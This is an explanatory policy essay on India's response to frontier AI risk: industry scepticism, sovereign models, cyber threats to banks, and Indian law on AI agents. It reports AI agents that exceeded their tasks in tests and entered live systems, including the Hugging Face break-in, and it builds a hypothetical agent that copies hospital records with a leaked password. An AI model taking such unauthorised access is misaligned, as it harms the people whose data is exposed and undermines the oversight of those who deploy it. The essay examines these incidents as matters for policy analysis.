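Sridhar Vembu, co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, distrusts the people warning about AI's risks. He argued in September 2026 that if Anthropic and OpenAI think AI is advancing too fast, they can slow down without asking everyone else to do the same. The founders of Sarvam, the Bengaluru start-up, think India should stop depending on such companies and build its own AI. The two arguments often appear together, but India could have good reasons to build its own models even if all the companies' warnings were sincere.

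### What Vembu said

Vembu gave two interviews on 23 September, eleven days after Amodei's essay. In the first, published in Business Standard's *AI doom fears overstated, global pause unrealistic*, he said leading AI companies "want everyone to slow down so they can move faster" and monopolise the market. In the second, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can Slow Down Themselves'*, he told NDTV that nobody was putting a gun to their heads. He compared them to top students who tell the class not to study for an exam while secretly studying for it, and pointed out that they had launched new models within days of calling for a slowdown.

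He doubted that the supposed scheme would work. Too many models were competing, and the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, was falling fast. He thought this made it hard to justify valuations of more than a trillion dollars.

Vembu conceded that the risks of more capable systems merited more attention than before, though he was "absolutely not" worried about them himself. He was more concerned that people would lose skills and judgement. He cited an American study in which junior lawyers worked faster with AI but did not necessarily learn what they needed to do the work alone. Zoho might therefore restrict junior engineers' use of AI until they had mastered the basics.

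He expected regulation to follow the technology, as it did with cars, which were common before there were licences or speed limits. Governments usually do regulate this way, but it is less reassuring as a plan. Societies could learn from one car crash at a time, and people who fear a catastrophe doubt that they will be able to learn from AI accidents in the same way.

By 8 October he was more specific about one danger. At a cybersecurity event, he said attackers now had "cheap tokens to spend", so defenders had to find weaknesses first, according to webindia123's *Cheaper cost for superintelligence could empower cyber attackers, but also strengthen defence* (2026). He wanted India to go further and write software that engineers could prove had no exploitable flaws. In September he had used falling prices to argue against the leading companies' valuations, but now he was treating them as a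 security problem.

Three weeks later Vembu wrote on X that a risk was "getting ever more real". The full post, in The Indian Express' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu warns AI could let one person do the work* (2026), is about jobs, though the headline alone of IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) could suggest that he had changed his mind about catastrophe. He thought one person using AI could do the work of ten, and he expected a painful "rebalancing" of the economy rather than mass unemployment. Over five weeks he said more about cyberattacks and work, but he did not withdraw his doubts about catastrophe or about the companies' motives.

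### Why a company might not slow down alone

Vembu told the companies to slow down by themselves, but said in the same interview that the major laboratories had little incentive to stop while their competitors continued. He meant this as an objection to a worldwide halt, and it also explains why a company that sincerely wants to slow down might not do so alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Rathore described, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

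Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 points of profit. If they move at the same pace, they get 5 points each. If only one slows down, it keeps 1 point and its rival takes 9. Each company that continues at full speed also adds to the chance of a serious accident, which would bring lawsuits and tighter rules for the whole industry. Say that this costs both companies 3 points on average for each company that continues. The results are then:

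| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 6 points instead of 5. If B continues, A loses 1 point instead of 2. B is in the same position, so both continue and both lose a point, although they could have had 5 each by slowing down together. An enforceable agreement would change the outcome. With a fine of 2 points for continuing, a company that continued while the other slowed down would get 4 points instead of 6, and slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

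In this example, Vembu would be right if the expected loss from an accident were 5 points instead of 3, because A would then do better by slowing down even if B carried on. A company that believed its own work added that much danger should therefore stop without waiting for anyone. The usual reply, which may be true but which every company in the race can give, is that a rival would soon build the same thing, so stopping would remove little of the danger. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quoted one version: "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead."

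Companies can do some things alone. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that Meta had put safety first by, among other things, delaying the launch of its Muse model for months, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators before its rivals did. But a company can take either step without improving its models more slowly, since it can keep training a model it has not released. Vembu's point is therefore a good one about launches and inspections, which companies control themselves, but weaker about the pace of research.

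### Testing the charge of self-interest

Other Indian technologists share his suspicion, including Ravindran, who thinks the West is protecting its lead. Vishal Sikka, who had warned in February about reckless swarms of agents, dismissed the idea of AI ending humanity as nonsense. In Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), he noted that the warnings came from people in elite laboratories and said, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is."

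If the warnings were a ploy, the companies would probably ask more of their rivals than of themselves. The new models that followed the calls for a slowdown are consistent with that, but Anthropic's promise on evaluators is not, because it gave outsiders access to Anthropic first.

Whether a joint slowdown would protect the leaders also depends on its rules. Requiring every developer to buy a costly licence would hurt small companies most, while OpenAI could easily afford it. Limiting only the most capable models would hold back the leaders while Sarvam and other companies caught up. Amodei's proposal is closer to a limit on the most capable models, though its common safety standards could become expensive for newcomers if governments applied them widely.

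The companies' finances offer a better argument for the charge than monopoly does. Nikhil Kamath, the investor who co-founded the stockbroker Zerodha, estimated that the world was investing about $1 trillion a year in AI, while revenue was between $100 billion and $200 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Raise capital now’* (2026). Companies spending so much more than they earn might welcome an agreed break from spending. They also need to impress investors, and a warning that a product could overpower humanity also implies that the product is very powerful.

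But a warning may be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argued in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that people could believe both that the AI bosses were trying to fool them and that AI might kill them. Evidence that does not depend on the bosses' word is a better test of the warnings than motive. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so OpenAI cannot have invented it as marketing.

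Several people have also issued warnings at some cost to themselves, or without an AI company to promote:

- Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he was due to receive his shares.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 and called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary". He has since told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not an unreasonable estimate", while admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible one.
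- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.
- Ravindran and Gopal, who are academics, have asked for independent testing of frontier models. Ravindran told Warrier that his biggest fear was people rushing to deploy AI before it was ready.

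A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The academics might also gain a little, since new testing programmes would need researchers. People with no frontier company to defend still disagree about the worst case. Hinton takes extinction seriously, whereas Ravindran says that purely frightening accounts of AI are fear-mongering.

Vembu has interests too. Zoho was developing several AI models in October 2025, according to TelecomTalk's *What They Said* (2025), so broad restrictions on developers could affect it. But the AI boom is also hurting his company. He wrote in October 2026 that server prices had risen fourfold and that Zoho had told its employees not to expect their usual pay rises. A slower race might well save him money, so it would be too simple to dismiss his scepticism as self-serving.

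### Sarvam's case for Indian AI

Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam stressed the danger of AI more than Vembu did, and he wants India to build AI defences and develop AI faster. He told a media conclave on 26 September that AI "is a weapon system now". The Free Press Journal reported that he found the idea of pacing difficult even technically and described "models deciding amongst themselves" as crazy.

India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, made a more detailed case for Indian military AI in October. The armed forces want AI to combine data from many sources, help find targets and pass information quickly from sensors to weapons. Singh said that India had to develop its own system because of the data involved, and that foreign suppliers might refuse to share the technology or be too risky to rely on. According to Indian Defense News' *India To Build Indigenous Military AI Layer* (2026), he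 did not rule out working with friendly countries, but he planned to "piggyback" on companies the IndiaAI Mission had already chosen.

Sarvam, one of those companies, announced a five-year agreement on 27 October to build AI for the army, navy and air force. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* reported that a separate division called Chanakya would do the work with Sarvam's own models. The company promised to keep human oversight of operational decisions. How well that oversight works will depend on whether officers have time to question the targets the software suggests.

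Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, makes the economic and political case. He told the Financial Times that he fears India could become a "digital colony", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'*. In November he compared exporting data and importing intelligence to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported textiles. He also warned against depending on technology whose "kill-switch" was in another country, according to Financial Express' *India must build AI, not rent it* (2026).

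The kill-switch is his strongest point. No Indian ministry could have reversed the American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June. But Indian models would solve only part of the problem as long as they ran on imported chips. Raghavan accepts that India is far from making its own chips and that his plan would take a decade. A year earlier, Vembu had described the restrictions on GPUs as a risk.

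Raghavan's trade argument is weaker. He regards free foreign AI services as dumping, the practice of selling abroad below cost to drive out local competitors. Business Today (2026) reported that in February he asked for a policy response and wanted the government to become an early customer for Indian alternatives. Sarvam would benefit from both. The government could buy Indian models without hurting ChatGPT users, but limits on free services would make AI more expensive for students and small businesses, which people who put adoption first want to avoid.

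### Kamath's objection

Kamath thinks "the odds are low" that an Indian company will build frontier models, because only two or three countries have enough risk capital, money that investors are prepared to lose. NDTV (2026) reported that he suggested building an inference company instead, one that runs trained models to answer requests. It could run open-source models for businesses, keep their data private and use India's cheap electricity. He estimates that data-centre capacity costs 30–40% less to set up in India than in the West.

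Pratyush Kumar had been far more optimistic in August. He said India could reach the frontier by Independence Day in August 2027 with an investment of $10 billion, according to The Indian Express' *‘India can reach AI frontier in one year with $10-billion push’* (2026). That sum is more than 40 times the $234 million Sarvam raised in June, and nearly two and a half times all private investment in Indian AI in 2025. But if Kamath's global estimate is right, the world puts that much into AI about every four days.

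Much of the global spending goes to serving customers rather than training models, so the comparison does not prove Pratyush Kumar wrong. But the frontier would keep moving while India caught up. He cited China as a country that had built competitive models with far fewer chips than the United States, but acknowledged in The Indian Express' *The verdict on whether India has game in AI* (2026) that China has significantly more chips than India. In a discussion of voice services, he also said that Sarvam's models were five times cheaper than a small OpenAI model. This is good evidence that Sarvam can compete on price in a market it knows well, but not much evidence about the frontier.

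Vembu's position is between theirs. He wants India to master the technology by spending $100–200 million on basic research rather than tens of billions on developing and deploying models.

Kamath's objection is convincing as investment advice, but it does not answer the defence argument, because an army may need a model it controls even if a better one exists abroad. He and Raghavan also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Raghavan concedes that renting may be cheaper in the short term and also wants open-source systems that Indians can run locally, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success*. A foreign open-source model running on Indian servers keeps data in India, and its developer cannot switch it off, but India would still depend on foreign developers to publish the next one.

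### Would Indian models reduce frontier risk?

Indian models could reduce some of the risk in India. Banks and ministries could look for weaknesses in their software without sending the code abroad, and engineers who had trained large models would be better at testing foreign ones. Vembu's provably secure software would help against attackers of any kind. However, a proof covers only the properties that engineers thought to specify and cannot stop an employee from giving away a password. Indian models would also slightly reduce the power of a few American and Chinese companies.

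Indian-built models would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control of frontier AI. A model for Indian languages does not make OpenAI's agents any safer, and it would not have stopped them from breaking into Hugging Face. Most Indians who use ChatGPT would probably keep using it unless the Indian alternative were as good or much cheaper.

If Sarvam reached the frontier, it could add to the danger. A third company in the payoff example would be another source of accidents and another party that had to agree to slow down. India could reduce the added risk by accepting outside evaluators and strict security from the start, but Pratyush Kumar's one-year deadline would leave little time for either. MeitY sources have argued that India need not pause its research because it is not at the frontier, and that argument would no longer apply if Kumar's plan succeeded.

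## Whether frontier AI risk reaches India and whether India can affect it

On 15 October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported that AI agents being tested by their developers had gone beyond their assigned tasks and got into the live systems of Indian organisations. Frontier AI risk had therefore already reached India, at least in a mild form. Whether India can reduce that risk is harder to answer, because the companies that build frontier models are abroad.

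### Attacks on Indian systems

In a notice rated critical in its *Advisories*, CERT-In said AI companies had told it that their agents had read Indian business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In had separately found criminals using freely available AI agents to break into Indian companies for money.

None of the organisations that the companies' agents entered had noticed the intrusion. In every case the developer discovered it in an internal review and chose to report it. In the criminal attacks, agents cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, and attackers came back within days, on a larger scale, to victims who had fixed only part of the problem.

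CERT-In did not name the organisations, developers or models involved in the test incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. Outsiders so far cannot judge how close any incident came to serious damage. The accidental intrusions and the criminal attacks also need different remedies. Developers could have prevented the accidental ones by containing their tests properly, but the criminals used open-source tools, which nobody can recall.

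CERT-In had warned about frontier models six months earlier, in April, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. CERT-In said such models could make attacks easier for less skilled people, as reported in Business Standard's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies*. It told companies to assume that attackers could exploit a newly found critical flaw "within hours, not weeks". The October findings on speed fit that warning, although CERT-In linked the criminal campaign to open-source tools rather than to Mythos.

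### The worry about banks

Indian financial authorities took Mythos seriously well before the Hugging Face incident. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, met the heads of banks in April and called the model "a new challenge". According to *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps, draw action plan* (Kawale and Panda, 2026), the Reserve Bank then told banks to test themselves against such models and have a board-approved plan by the end of June.

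*Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), a chapter of the Reserve Bank of India's June report on financial stability, warns that an automated attack could disrupt a single bank, expose its customers' data and cost it money. If many banks share the same weakness or rely on the same few suppliers, one attack could hurt them all.

Indian banks share suppliers. In a Reserve Bank survey of financial institutions, about 93% of respondents relied partly or substantially on outside firms for cybersecurity work, according to Outlook Money's *AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Seen As Biggest Risk In The Next 12 Months*. Respondents ranked AI-enabled attacks as the top cyber risk for the coming year. Most rated their own preparedness "developing" or "intermediate", and only a few rated it "mature".

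These answers are hard to reconcile with what the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told reporters in June. He said the bank was "fully prepared to address AI-led risks", according to NDTV Profit's *RBI Yet To Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos, Prepared For AI Risks*. Sitharaman had said that banks' defences might be insufficient. Malhotra may have been describing the regulator's readiness rather than that of every bank. In any case, the survey measured institutions' fears, which are weaker evidence than actual attacks.

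### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is thinner. Gopal wrote that Anthropic's September report on misuse described five blocked attempts to use its models to speed up work on harmful biological agents. One was the request about chikungunya, which already circulates in India. A blocked request shows that somebody wanted help, but not that they could have done the laboratory work. Gopal also mentions no Indian target.

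An engineered outbreak that started abroad could still kill people in India. Covid-19 reached the country within weeks of its discovery in China. There is little doubt that a biological catastrophe would reach India too, and the main uncertainty is how much AI adds to the chance of one.

### Dependence on foreign models

India has already lost access to frontier models once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*. The department acted because of a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic complied but called the order an overreaction to a narrow problem. It argued that the same standard would stop every new launch in the industry, according to *Anthropic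 Pauses Foreign AI Access Over US Directive* (2026).

The order came in the same month that some Indian companies and government agencies had received Mythos, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. A week before the order, Tata Consultancy Services had announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Neehar Pathare, who runs the cybersecurity firm 63SATS, said companies would have to go back to older tools and manual checks, so fixing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) also quotes Pankit Desai of Sequretek, who was calmer and thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback.

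Less than two weeks later, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions had their access back, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*. India was still waiting in mid-July, when S. Krishnan of MeitY was negotiating with Washington and Anthropic. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "war room" to look for flaws with other models, which officials thought had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. The agency had access to Mythos by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Ministry sources said it would use the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

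Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded in India because of the delay. But Washington's restrictions on the models, which were meant to make America and perhaps the world safer, took a defensive tool away from Indian banks. India is therefore exposed to risks from other governments' attempts to control frontier models as well as from the models themselves.

### How sceptics read the same evidence

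Indian government sources played down CERT-In's findings the day after it published them. They told the Press Trust of India that the incident had involved no significant organisation, no major financial loss and no vital information, according to ETV Bharat's *No Major Financial Loss Involved, but AI Agent Incident Early Warning* (2026). But they also called the incident an early warning and said the coming consultation paper might consider limits on AI agents.

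The sceptics' best argument comes from CERT-In itself, which said the agents exploited ordinary weaknesses such as exposed passwords and overly generous permissions. Jaydeep Singh of the security company Kaspersky said that familiar entry points like these accounted for more than 80% of the attacks it investigated in 2025. On this view, India's problem is basic security, which competent engineers already know how to fix.

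Fast, automatic attacks are older than AI agents. Gopal reports a remark by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, recalls that hackers once told the US Senate they could crash the internet in minutes, and that an American defence secretary predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbour". Some claims about AI have also been discredited. A 2025 MIT paper attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, but was withdrawn after other experts examined it.

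There is also reassuring evidence from Indian finance. Outlook Business reported that the Reserve Bank's survey found robust practices for checking important systems for weaknesses, and that about 93% of respondents had little or no exposure to outdated or unsupported software in critical services. An executive told Kawale and Panda that UPI is safer because only approved institutions can join it.

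The sceptics are right that better passwords and narrower permissions would have stopped much of what CERT-In saw, but they are less convincing on how much the danger has grown. The victims had not fixed these familiar weaknesses, and those whose records the tested agents read never noticed. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that CERT-In concluded AI had exploited such flaws "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". There is good evidence that AI is making familiar attacks on Indian targets quicker and more frequent, but no comparable evidence that a catastrophe is developing.

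### India's means of influence

India has no way to control how American or Chinese companies train their models. It has several ways that could change the products those companies sell in India, and one or two that might affect how the companies test their models.

India's most obvious source of influence over developers is its market. Columnist Ajay Kumar pointed in Business Standard to the country's 1.45 billion people and its contribution of nearly 17% to global economic growth. The government could make sales conditional on test results or incident reports, and a developer would comply if its Indian business were worth more than the cost. Regulators have used market access to change companies' practices before. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later with clearer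 privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred Mastercard from adding new customers in the country because the company had not met a rule on storing payment data there. The bank lifted the ban the following year, once Mastercard complied.

Those regulators asked for changes that were cheap compared with leaving the market. Delaying its best model would cost a company far more, and India has many users but few paying firms. A ban would also hurt Indian users first. In June, an Indian official told Das and Aryan that the American order would reduce Anthropic's revenue in the long term, so it was up to the companies to find a way out. Anthropic did object, but it obeyed the order, since a company has to obey its own government even when customers put pressure on it.

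Developers also want data centres in India. The investor Rajan Anandan told The Indian Express that companies had announced more than $400 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in India since the February summit. India could require operators to secure their buildings to a high standard, report incidents and shut down a dangerous system on official orders. A host government usually gains bargaining power once a data centre is built, because the investor cannot move it, so investors ask for guarantees before they build. India is also competing with other countries for these projects, and it still needs foreign chips, since the factories it is building are not for advanced AI chips. Even a strict rule would cover only machines in India, and a developer could train and test its riskiest models elsewhere.

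Indian engineers work throughout the American AI industry, but India cannot direct them. Employees have sometimes changed a company's behaviour. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after thousands of its staff protested, but no foreign government organised that protest. India's engineers would probably have more influence if they built things that AI developers wanted to buy or copy. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho thinks India is "very strong in the code and verification part" of software, webindia123 reported, and could build tools that check AI-written code before anyone uses it. If these tools were cheap and reliable, developers might adopt them without any diplomacy.

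India could act soonest through procurement. CERT-In has advised developers to put technical limits on which systems an agent can reach, to stop it automatically if it uses passwords without permission, and to let an independent person shut it down. This is only advice, but ministries and state-owned banks could write it into their contracts, and developers would then have to build the controls to win their business. In one Singapore government project, officials at first limited AI coding agents to internal staff and low-risk systems, with no external tools, while they tested the safeguards, Free Press Journal reported. Those limits changed how the government used the product, but not how the developer trained it. To affect the developer's own tests, a buyer would also have to require evidence about them in the contract, and only a large customer could expect to get it.

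Joining an international testing network would help India find problems before a model is released. Britain has strengthened its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, and the Business Standard article on institutional risk suggested that India consider a similar independent institution. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of such institutes in November 2024, but India was not a founder. India could contribute the tests Gopal wants, which would cover Indian languages and systems close to UPI. A developer that learned of a weakness in Telugu or Bengali before launch could fix it fairly cheaply. But these networks mainly share methods and run joint tests. They cannot stop a launch, and their members still depend on companies for early access.

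A coalition of states outside the US-China rivalry could strengthen the other means. If India, France, Brazil and Japan all demanded the same test, a developer would find it much harder to abandon all four markets than just one. France is a plausible partner, since President Emmanuel Macron said in June that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*). So far, though, the AI summits and BRICS have produced declarations rather than binding duties.

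The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a more hopeful precedent. Most countries joined it, though the United States, China, Russia and India did not. Its members destroyed tens of millions of their own mines. A similar coalition on frontier AI would have no frontier models to give up, so it would have to rely on market access and on shaming the companies.

India would also have to decide how neutral it is. Gopal noted that Dario Amodei's plan combines slower development with tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Gopal feared that this would mainly protect American companies from the cheap Chinese models that poorer countries use. India could offer to support common tests in return for continued access to open models. It would have been awkward for India to press Washington on this while asking it for access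 to Mythos.

### An expected-loss example

People who worry about extinction sometimes argue that even a little influence over the risk would be worth having. They multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill to get the expected loss. India has about 1.45 billion people, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean an expected loss of 14.5 million lives in India.

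Now suppose that an Indian policy reduced the chance by 0.001 percentage points, from 1% to 0.999%. It would save 14,500 Indian lives in expectation. The policy would almost certainly make no difference to the outcome, but there would be a 1-in-100,000 chance that it saved everyone.

The calculation has three parts:

*lives saved = population × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the policy removes*

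Only the population is known. In the example, the policy removes a thousandth of the risk. Different guesses give very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe | Policy removes 1/1,000 of it | Policy removes 1/100,000 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145,000 lives | 1,450 lives |
| 1% | 14,500 lives | 145 lives |
| 0.01% | 145 lives | About 1 life |

The top row uses Geoffrey Hinton's figure, but none of the rows is based on a measurement. The columns are just as uncertain, because they depend on whether India's contracts, tests and coalitions would change anything inside a foreign laboratory. Someone who thinks they would change nothing would enter zero for the columns, and the size of the population would then make no difference.

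Critics distrust such calculations mainly because the enormous number of deaths makes almost any guess look important. An advocate who can choose both unknown figures can justify nearly any policy. The policy might also make things worse, for instance by slowing a careful developer and helping a reckless one, in which case the number of lives saved should be negative. The figure of 14,500 also looks as precise as an estimate from a vaccine trial, though it isn't based on any trial or record of past catastrophes.

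A government that ignores the risk is also guessing that the risk, or its own influence over it, is close to zero. Doing the calculation at least requires people to state their guesses. It also gives a reason to work with other countries, because a policy that saved 14,500 Indians in expectation would save about 80,000 people worldwide, so a government that counted only its own citizens would do too little.

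The formula is more useful for checking what someone must believe than for producing a total. Suppose the money for an AI policy could instead save 1,000 lives through safer roads. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the policy would have to reduce that risk by about one part in 14,500 to save as many lives in expectation. No existing evidence could distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

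## Whether existing law and the AI Safety Institute can handle frontier risk

India can press foreign AI companies to make safer models only if somebody can test the models and some law gives the results legal force. The government has announced the India AI Safety Institute to do the testing, but the institute is a long way from being able to test frontier models. Enforcement relies on laws that Parliament wrote to deal with hackers, websites and personal data. These laws cover more than their critics sometimes suggest, but almost all of them apply only after something has gone wrong.

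### The India AI Safety Institute

In December 2024, the opposition MP Derek O'Brien asked whether the planned institute would advise rather than regulate. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described India's AI rankings, GPU plans and student fellowships but did not answer his question.

Vaishnaw announced the institute the following month. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would follow a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small centre hands out projects to universities, companies and research bodies. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited partners to apply. Each would set up a "cell" to do its assigned work. The institute's mandate was to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines, train people and prepare India for "next-generation AI systems". The mandate gave it no power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

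The institute may not yet exist as an organisation. The 2025 invitation described it as established, but a government release of 29 July 2026, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, said it "is being established". *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add safety projects after the institute was formally constituted. None of these statements names a director or says how many staff the institute has.

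The IndiaAI Mission set aside only ₹20.46 crore, a little over $2 million, for all its work on safe and trusted AI over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's total budget and about a fifth of what it reserved for overheads and contingencies, according to figures in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Britain's equivalent of India's AI Safety Institute started in 2023 with £100 million.

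The money pays for 13 research projects. The mission chose eight from more than 2,000 responses to its first call and another five from over 400 proposals in the second round (Press Information Bureau, 2025). If the whole budget went to the projects, each would get about ₹1.6 crore on average. Most concern present harms. For example, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems, and the non-profit Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit for auditing algorithms. The project closest to frontier risk, at IIT Jodhpur, is on machine unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might one day use this to remove instructions for making a pathogen.

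Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", Ayush reported. His criticism is fair for frontier risk but too harsh if bias counts as a safety problem, since researchers at IIT Bombay published a test for social biases in Indian contexts in 2024. There is no public record of the AI Safety Institute testing a frontier model, before or after release.

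### What testing a frontier model would take

The institute would not necessarily need a law to begin testing models. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, under voluntary agreements with the company. India could ask for similar terms, but it would need several things that ordinary customers do not get.

Testers would need the model some weeks before launch, while the developer could still fix what they found. They would also need a version without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it very well, and a later jailbreak could remove the refusal. Ravindran and Joshi noted that a company must turn safeguards off to measure a model's raw capabilities, but in OpenAI's case no monitoring remained to catch what the agents did next. The institute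 would therefore need a sealed test environment, independent monitoring and people who know how agents escape. Access to the model's recorded reasoning would also help, because the records for some agents in the July break-in included a note that their target was probably out of bounds.

CERT-In took months to get access to Mythos, though selected users already had it. Persuading a company to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be harder, especially for an institute with no known staff. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. The Indian-language tests that Gopal wants would give companies a practical reason to cooperate, since British and American testers are less likely to run them.

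### An AI agent in a hospital's records

To test the law on a specific case, suppose that in December 2026 a five-person company in Pune uses an AI agent to chase unpaid insurance claims. An American developer built the model and runs it on its own servers. The agent lacks medical details it needs to complete some claims. It finds a password that a private hospital in Nagpur carelessly left online, logs in and copies 40,000 patients' records. Nobody told it to do this, and the hospital is not one of the company's clients.

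The case is invented, but CERT-In reported similar behaviour by developers' test agents in October. These are the main legal provisions that would apply:

| Provision | What it means here | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, section 43 | A person who enters a computer system or copies data without permission owes the victim compensation | Yes |
| Information Technology Act, section 66 | Doing so dishonestly or fraudulently is a crime, with up to three years in prison | Yes |
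| Information Technology Act, section 43A | A company whose negligence exposes sensitive personal data owes compensation to those who lose by it | Yes, until its repeal takes effect, due in May 2027 |
| CERT-In Directions of April 2022 | Companies and public bodies must report a break-in within six hours of noticing it | Yes |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, section 8 | Whoever controls personal data must protect it and disclose breaches | No, due in May 2027 |

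The 2027 dates come from the timetable that MeitY published in November 2025, which the government could still change.

Both the hospital and the Pune company would have to report the break-in to CERT-In. Ministry sources probably had this duty in mind in September when, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), they said that such incidents already had to be reported. However, the six-hour deadline starts running only when somebody notices the break-in, and none of the organisations in the October cases did. The developer might be the only one to know. CERT-In has said that its Directions also apply to foreign companies serving Indian users, but it would struggle to punish one with no office in India.

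The patients might not find out, because the data protection act does not oblige the hospital to tell them until section 8 takes effect. After that, the hospital must inform them without delay and send the new Data Protection Board a detailed report within 72 hours. It could also be fined up to ₹250 crore for poor security, but the money would go to the government. Section 43A, one of the patients' routes to compensation, is due to be repealed when section 8 takes effect. They could still sue for negligence in the civil courts, which are notoriously slow.

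MeitY has made this protection sound more complete than it is. In March 2026 it told Parliament's IT committee that safeguards under the data protection act applied to foreign AI platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*. The government's July statement listed the act first among its measures for AI in public services. Most of the act's duties that would protect a patient were not yet in force on either date.

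### Who pays

The hospital would probably claim first against the Pune company. Section 43 would help the hospital because it does not require proof that anyone meant to break in. But it applies to a "person", and software is not a person in Indian law, so the company could argue that it never entered the hospital's system and never asked the agent to. The hospital would reply that a business is responsible for the tools it uses. It could point to section 11 of the same act, which attributes an electronic message to the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed to send it automatically. Section 11 was written for messages and contracts, so a court might not extend it to a break-in.

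A criminal case would be much weaker, because no human acted dishonestly. That would change if the company's staff saw what the agent was doing and let it carry on.

The hospital could also bring a claim against the American developer, which has far more money. Section 75 extends the Information Technology Act to acts committed abroad that involve a computer in India. The hospital would still have to show that the developer, rather than its customer, was responsible for the agent's access. It would need the records of what the agent did and why, most of which would be on the developer's servers. The contract between the two companies might make the Pune company solely responsible, but it would not bind the hospital.

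The lawyer Prashant Mali told Free Press Journal that the law "still lacks clarity" on how developers, deployers, platforms and users should share liability. The hospital case supports him, because the hospital could sue under an existing law, but nobody can say with much confidence who would lose.

Even if the patients clearly won their case, they might collect little. Compensation of ₹10,000 for each patient would come to ₹40 crore, which would bankrupt most five-person companies. Mali wants compulsory insurance for high-risk autonomous systems. The insurance would pay victims when the company could not, and it would give insurers a reason to check an agent's permissions before covering it. No insurer could cover the losses from a catastrophe, so the law would have to prevent the harm rather than rely on compensation afterwards.

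### Who could stop the agent

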